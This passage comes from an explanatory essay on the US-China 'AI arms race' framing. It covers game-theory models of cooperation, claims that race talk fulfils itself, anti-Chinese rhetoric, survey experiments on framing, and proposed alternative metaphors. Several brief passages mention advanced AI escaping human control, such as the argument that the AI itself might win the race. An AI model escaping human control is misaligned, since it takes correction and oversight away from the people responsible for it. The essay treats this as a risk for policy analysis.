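Researchers invent the payoffs, so they can get either answer by choosing them. In the example above, raising the value of racing alone from 3 to 5 reversed the conclusion about whether trust can work. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom and other quantities. This makes it easier to see which estimates a disagreement is about, though it doesn't make the estimates any better.

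Each country is also a single player in these models. Abraham and colleagues leave out what individual firms do and assume that governments guide them. But several American companies and several Chinese ones are competing, and a company secretly breaking the rules could look exactly like a government cheating. Both governments would first need enough control over their own companies to keep a promise. The laws needed to carry out a treaty would also ease the race between companies within each country, an advantage that two-player models leave out.

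Other countries might join the race later, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. They think two players are a fair simplification for now, because few countries have the computing power and expertise.

Governments aren't single players either. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also has an election to win within four years, which can favour policies that harm the country in the long run. This is a more serious problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument. They count the concentration of power as a harm that comes with winning, and for most citizens it would be, but the few people who expected to control the superintelligence might see it as a benefit. Losing control of the AI would be just as bad for them as for everyone else, so that danger is a better basis for an agreement.

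An agreement may also become harder to keep as AGI gets closer. When two players repeat a game indefinitely, each can punish the other later for cheating now, and this threat can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once and ends the game. As long as it is unlikely to arrive in any given round, countries have a lot to gain from continuing to cooperate. As it gets closer, cheating becomes more tempting because there may be no later round in which to punish it. Governments may take the risks seriously only when AGI looks close, and by then the threat of punishment is least effective.

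## Does the framing help or harm cooperation?

If governments race mainly because they expect their rivals to, people who keep saying that a race is under way might help to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this worry early, in a draft of *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) dated November 2017, four months after China released its national AI plan. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of racing and of somebody winning.

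Talk of an arms race could do harm even if nobody were racing, for example if a minister dropped a safety rule because of a foreign project that didn't exist. An actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make war more likely. A country that won might end up with power over everybody else, even if it had raced carefully. These dangers need different remedies, since OpenAI and Google would still be competing for the same customers if politicians stopped saying "arms race".

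Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that talk of an AI race reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more sceptical and now calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

### How could words get in the way?

Race talk can make some arguments politically risky. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, says people use the framing to resist calls for restraint. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel in Washington with two Chinese scientists on the "existential threat" from AI. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said lawmakers who called for more regulation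 were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

According to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, some people also blamed Chinese propaganda for local opposition to data centres. Experts called it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving this opposition, because Chinese state media usually join arguments Americans are already having.

None of these attacks addressed Sanders's claim that advanced AI could escape human control, which is true or false regardless of who sat next to him. The attacks didn't end the debate, and by September the Trump administration was holding its own talks on AI with Chinese officials. A senator can withstand this kind of criticism more easily than a Chinese-born researcher or an official who needs a security clearance. Nobody seems to have counted how many such researchers and officials have turned down invitations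 or kept quiet to avoid it.

Chinese officials can also hear what Americans say to each other. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Wall Street analysts in February 2025 that "we are at war with China". A reader in Beijing may find it hard to tell how much of this was salesmanship. Each side in a security dilemma has to guess what the other intends, and hostile language makes the worst guess seem more likely. The Chinese conference participant was describing this problem when they said that Trump's AI Action Plan had made it harder to argue for guardrails.

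### Can the story make itself true?

Several critics call the arms race framing a self-fulfilling prophecy. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, gives the most detailed version of this argument. She points out that presenting AI as a threat to survival works only if the audience accepts it, and that the audience includes Chinese leaders as well as American officials. If Chinese leaders believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate permanently, they have a reason to catch up, whatever the sacrifice. If they think they can't catch up, they have a reason to stop American development instead, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips. She fears that this could lead to an attack on Taiwan.

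For the prophecy to fulfil itself, four things have to happen:

- American leaders say that the two countries are racing to AGI and that the winner will dominate.
- Chinese leaders believe this, or believe that the Americans do.
- They put more effort into AGI than they would have otherwise.
- Americans take this effort as proof that they were right, and speed up.

The middle two steps are hard to observe. Beijing has paid more attention to AGI in 2026, which fits the prophecy, but AI also improved enormously in those years, which would have drawn any government's attention. Werner's examples of Chinese reactions are restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024. She presents both as retaliation for American export controls, so they were responses to actions rather than speeches. Belief in a race helped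 to bring about those controls, which suggests that the framing matters mostly through the policies it helps to justify.

There is also some evidence against the idea that talk of a race creates one. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, and there is still no public sign of a Chinese state programme to reach AGI first. If such talk had a strong tendency to create a race, nine years would probably have been enough. A critic could answer that for most of this time Americans meant a military or economic race, and that talk of a race to AGI became common in Washington only after ChatGPT.

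Rendall and colleagues compare today's technology lobby with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had special access to information and stood to gain from competitive policies. The effects of such exaggeration are hard to trace, as a false alarm from the Cold War shows. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though the Americans were ahead. The United States went on to build about a thousand long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually built more. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build them, including their humiliating retreat over Cuba in 1962, so the false alarm may have contributed a lot or very little to the Soviet buildup.

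Rendall and colleagues think only Washington is so far promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. But China's planners had already said in 2017 that other countries had started the broader competition in AI. When each side sincerely believes it is responding to the other, changing the language on one side does not change the other's belief.

### Anti-Chinese rhetoric

McInerney (2024) argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that the arms race framing is racialised, and that its critics have usually said little about racism. In her view, the framing relies on the idea of a "clash of civilizations", in which China and the West are separate and opposed cultures. It also revives older images of Asian people, including the "Yellow Peril", the racist belief that East Asians threatened to overwhelm the West, and techno-Orientalism, which portrays Asia as technologically advanced but inhuman. She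 calls fears of Chinese AI that draw on both images "Yellow Techno-Peril".

Povolny found similar language after DeepSeek released R1. She writes that many commentators had come to see the race as a battle over the future of human progress that the Chinese had to lose. The AI Now Institute objects to calls for "clean networks" free of Chinese technology because the phrase portrays China as dirty. It adds that talk of a "values war" between two countries implies that the rest of the world has no values of its own.

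Governments with conflicting interests can bargain, but describing the AI race as a conflict between incompatible civilisations makes a bargain sound naive. McInerney thinks such rhetoric rules out peaceful alternatives. That may be too strong, since American and Soviet leaders also described their conflict as one between ways of life and still signed arms control treaties.

One can criticise the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance without the arms race framing. Many of the people it surveils are Chinese. It helps to distinguish claims about what the Communist Party does, which readers can check, from claims about what Chinese people are like.

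### What have experiments measured?

The experiment closest to the subject is part of a survey of 2,000 American adults from 2018. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe describe it in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. Zhang and Dafoe then divided people at random into four groups. A control group read nothing more, and each of the others read one short news article:

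- A nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official from the National Security Council.
- An article on risks said that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning about war, and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

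Everyone then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both more military investment in AI and more cooperation. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so wanting more military AI barely predicted whether someone wanted cooperation. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29% also favoured more military investment. Many voters don't think they have to choose between the two, even when politicians present them as alternatives.

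Most of the articles had little effect, but the one quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. Zhang and Dafoe report no similar change in support for cooperation, although people who read that article were more likely to see military investment and cooperation as incompatible. They concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain the trade-off between the two policies.

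The 27% figure is hard to interpret because a percentage change in agreement depends on how researchers number the answers. A fall from 4 to 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 is 25%. If the same answers are numbered from −2 to 2, the fall is from 1 to 0, or 100%. The direction of the effect is therefore more informative than its size. The article quoting Hawking also had oddly little effect, since it gave the same warning about war. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive, the appeal to common humanity distracted from the warning, or one of the two results was due to chance.

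A bigger limitation is that everyone, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares different messages about an arms race and can't measure the effect of the framing itself. If the opening paragraph made everyone more hostile to China, the experiment could not have detected it. That might be why the nationalist article had so little further effect.

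Another part of the survey suggests that Americans saw some chance of cooperation. On average, they put the likelihood that the two countries would cooperate at 48% for making AI's values match people's and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy.

Experiments on the broader "China threat" do include people who saw no message. In September 2023, researchers repeated and extended an experiment designed by political scientist Rachel Myrick, this time on 3,335 American Democrats and Republicans. One group read nothing. The other three read that intelligence reports had warned of China's military build-up, theft of technological information and subsidies for Chinese companies. The warnings came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, depending on the group.

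People who read a warning were more willing to spend money on the military and strategic industries, reduce trade with China, and restrict scientific exchanges. The estimated effect was towards tougher policy for all 24 combinations of policy, party and messenger. Yet readers were not significantly more likely to call China a threat, perhaps because many people already considered it one. The result on scientific exchanges matters most here because joint work on AI safety would need them. However, the warnings did not mention an AI race, and people answered straight after writing down their reactions, so the effect may not have lasted.

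*Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study featured by Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, tests something closer to McInerney's concern. In transcripts from 2010 to 2020, CNN and Fox News both increasingly portrayed China as a threat, with Fox stressing the danger to the United States and CNN the danger to other countries and institutions. In a survey experiment, stories of either kind increased both support for hawkish policy and resentment of Asian Americans, especially among Republicans. This is good evidence that talk about a foreign government can affect how people see their neighbours, though again the stories were about China in general and not AI.

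Other claims about the framing's effects rest on less evidence. Imbrie and colleagues warned that its spread could undermine work on global standards and safety testing, but they measured only how often it appeared in the American press. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide to writing about AI for the public, lists international competition among the narratives that make the subject hard for people to navigate.

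No published experiment seems to have given people the same facts about Chinese AI with and without the language of a race. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run, but its results would only cover the public. The officials who negotiate agreements have intelligence briefings and may care less about a metaphor. Public opinion could still matter to a senator who expects voters to punish support for a treaty with China.

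### Is the framing accurate enough to defend?

People who use the race framing can argue that it is true. The oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, writes that for the United States and China, AI "is genuinely first-past-the-post". If so, avoiding the word "race" hides a real contest, and a government that failed to notice it could lose.

Most critics accept that the two countries compete, and Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, says that denying it would be naive. But they dispute the picture of two runners racing to one finish line, which fits some parts of the competition much better than others. In her essay *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle suggests that this picture might come from the leading AI companies' fight over market share, where one company's gain is close to being another's loss. She thinks people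 are tempted to project this battle onto countries, whose economies can all gain from a useful technology.

Werner, who opposes the framing, says it would be reasonable for companies to raise the alarm if Beijing were fully committed to AI and Washington lagged behind. In 2024 she thought the evidence showed that China was about a year behind. Her test is sensible, and it means critics can't dismiss the framing permanently, because the facts could change.

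Even an accurate statement can do harm. Truthfully announcing that a bank is short of cash may start the run that ruins it. Whether to make such a statement depends on what listeners can usefully do about it. A warning that China is ahead in drone production might lead to better air defences. A general warning that America must win the AI race gives officials much less guidance, and could lead them to treat any delay as dangerous.

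### Money and attention

The framing also helps secure public funding. Werner concedes that rivalry with China is essentially the only argument that now wins support from both American parties for large public investments, and says it even helped fund action on climate change. Someone who wants more money for AI safety might reasonably make the same argument.

The arms race framing could help fund some kinds of safety work. Protecting models from theft, for example, makes an accident or misuse less likely and also keeps the models out of China's hands. It is much harder to use fear of China to fund a laboratory that would share its work with Chinese scientists. The framing therefore tends to attract money to national projects, including safety projects, and to leave international ones without a sponsor.

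A politician who has spent years calling a rival an existential threat may struggle to justify an agreement with it. But voters may trust such a politician to make one more than they would trust a dove. Richard Nixon could visit Mao Zedong's China in 1972 partly because few people suspected him of being soft on communism. Trump's many statements about beating China may similarly have protected him from criticism when he announced a dialogue on AI with Xi Jinping.

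### Fear as a reason for arms control

CEPA, a think tank, calls the phrase "AI arms race" a symptom of intellectual laziness. It says people usually declare an arms race to demand more spending, criticise those in power, or appeal for measures that reduce risk. Researchers made the last kind of appeal in 2015, when they called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* also appeals for risk reduction. It cites the danger of an unrestrained arms race to argue that European and Asian countries, Australia and Canada should build safety frameworks themselves.

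Zhang and Dafoe's results give this use of the phrase some support. The only article that clearly changed opinions treated an arms race as a danger, and it made people less keen on military AI. The phrase may therefore matter less than whether a speaker warns people about losing the race, which gives them a reason to speed up, or about the race itself, which gives them a reason to look for a way out.

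The history of nuclear weapons is a mixed precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline and partial test ban only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They had been in an arms race for more than a decade by then, so the crisis probably did more to persuade them than the general idea of an arms race. Even governments frightened by AI would also need a suitable kind of agreement. Perry World House's collection argues that traditional arms control is badly suited to AGI and proposes new models, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses.

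### Can rivals cooperate while they race?

A last defence is that the framing can stay because countries can compete and cooperate at once. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue this in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They think each government is in a prisoner's dilemma and won't slow down alone, but that neither wants a cyber incident involving AI to spread into its own economy through shared software and supply chains. In their view, the United States can therefore work with China on safety without trusting it, sharing its most advanced models, or slowing its own development.

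Rendall and colleagues, who are much more worried about racing, also think that some safety work can continue despite rivalry. They note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share any method of controlling one. Sharing would also show that a country did not want a race.

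The comparison works only for some kinds of safety research. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but a technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too. OpenAI trained its language models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make them behave better, and this helped turn them into ChatGPT, a successful product. A government that believes it is in a race would hesitate to hand over such a technique. It could more easily share tests for dangerous abilities, or reports of how a model's safeguards failed.

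Cooperating without trust is also harder than Marina Zhang and Du suggest. A warning about an AI accident helps only if the other side believes it, and years of hearing that America is at war with China over AI won't encourage either country to believe the other. And an agreement that doesn't change the pace of development can't remove a danger caused by that pace.

### What could replace it?

In 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already looking for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. The most extensive recent attempt is *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays that grew out of a meeting in Cambridge that January. Its contributors include economists, historians, a former Japanese foreign minister and the two special envoys for the 2025 Paris summit.

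Verity Harding, who leads the project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, thinks leaders who believe in a race will follow one rule, "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that she prefers to compare AI with the space race, because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a system of rules. In 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

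The Trump administration uses the same space race comparison to argue that America must win, and most people remember the space race for its winner. So a speaker who wants to promote treaties would do better to talk about the treaty.

Martha Lane Fox, a British entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, suggests learning from aviation. Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, yet regulators test every new tool, and people throughout the industry learn from each other's mistakes. This model is attractive for AI systems that already have many users, because their faults show up often enough to learn from. It is less suitable for superintelligence, because aviation became safe over decades in which each crash killed a limited number of people and no government feared that a rival could use airliners to dominate the world.

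Coyle would rather governments talk about economic security. Components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods, and no country can build everything AI needs. She wants governments to identify the foreign suppliers they depend on most, support open-source models, use public purchasing to help domestic companies, and enforce competition law. These proposals are more practical than a slogan about winning, but governments also use the word "security" to justify controls and subsidies, so her alternative could end up supporting policies much like those it is meant to replace.

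Turobov wants people to look beyond the two powers. He and his colleagues analysed a decade of policy documents, 1,041 in all, from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. They expected rivalry to have divided these bodies, but found that they had arrived at similar priorities, such as holding people accountable for algorithms, protecting data and helping workers adapt.

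Approaches to AI governance often differ in method. To keep AI decisions open to challenge, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials with final authority, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov calls these approaches functionally equivalent and thinks countries could recognise each other's rules without copying them.

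His count is useful evidence that talk of an AI race hasn't stopped governments from writing about ethics, but it is weaker evidence of cooperation. Governments have agreed on broad aims for AI since 2019, but they mostly disagree about who has to do what. A person may also know that AI affected a decision without being able to have an official overturn it.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, keeps the race framing but changes what winning would mean. She argued in Time in 2023 that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, in which case rushing would be the losing move. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the race to people hurrying to pull a wooden horse into their city before their neighbours do, who may regret winning. Unlike Harding's comparison, this one is hard to turn into an argument for speed. However, it will persuade only people who already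 think that AI might escape human control, and it has little bearing on drones or trade.

Others want countries and companies to compete on safety, as in Amodei's "race to the top" or the European idea that ethical AI would win customers. This has the advantage of using ambitions people already have. It works when somebody rewards the safer competitor, which customers can do only if they can see which one is safer.

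### Would new words alone change anything?

Abiri makes one of the strongest claims for the power of the arms race narrative. He says it weakens regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to unenforceable statements of principle. But allies have agreed on few binding limits among themselves either, so many of those statements would probably have been unenforceable even without the narrative.

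Race language is also compatible with quite different policies. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Four months later he was negotiating with China over a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's government constantly talks about cooperation but also wants to lead the world in AI. The envoys who organised the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, reject the race framing altogether, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy, which published the Cambridge essays. Speakers at the summit still announced huge investments and talked about who would lead.

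People who benefit from the framing would find other words if it became unfashionable. Companies can talk about innovation when they want lighter rules, or sovereignty when they want government contracts. A new metaphor also would not remove the domestic pressures behind competition. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war who contributed to the Cambridge collection, notes that these pressures can keep states in a competition as much as any real need can.

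Different language could still help a little by making it easier for an official to propose a joint safety project or for a scientist to attend a meeting. It might help most in countries other than the United States and China. Coyle thinks the framing harms these countries because it makes their interest in AI look like choosing a side. Their officials have little to gain from repeating the framing, and they can stop without American or Chinese agreement.
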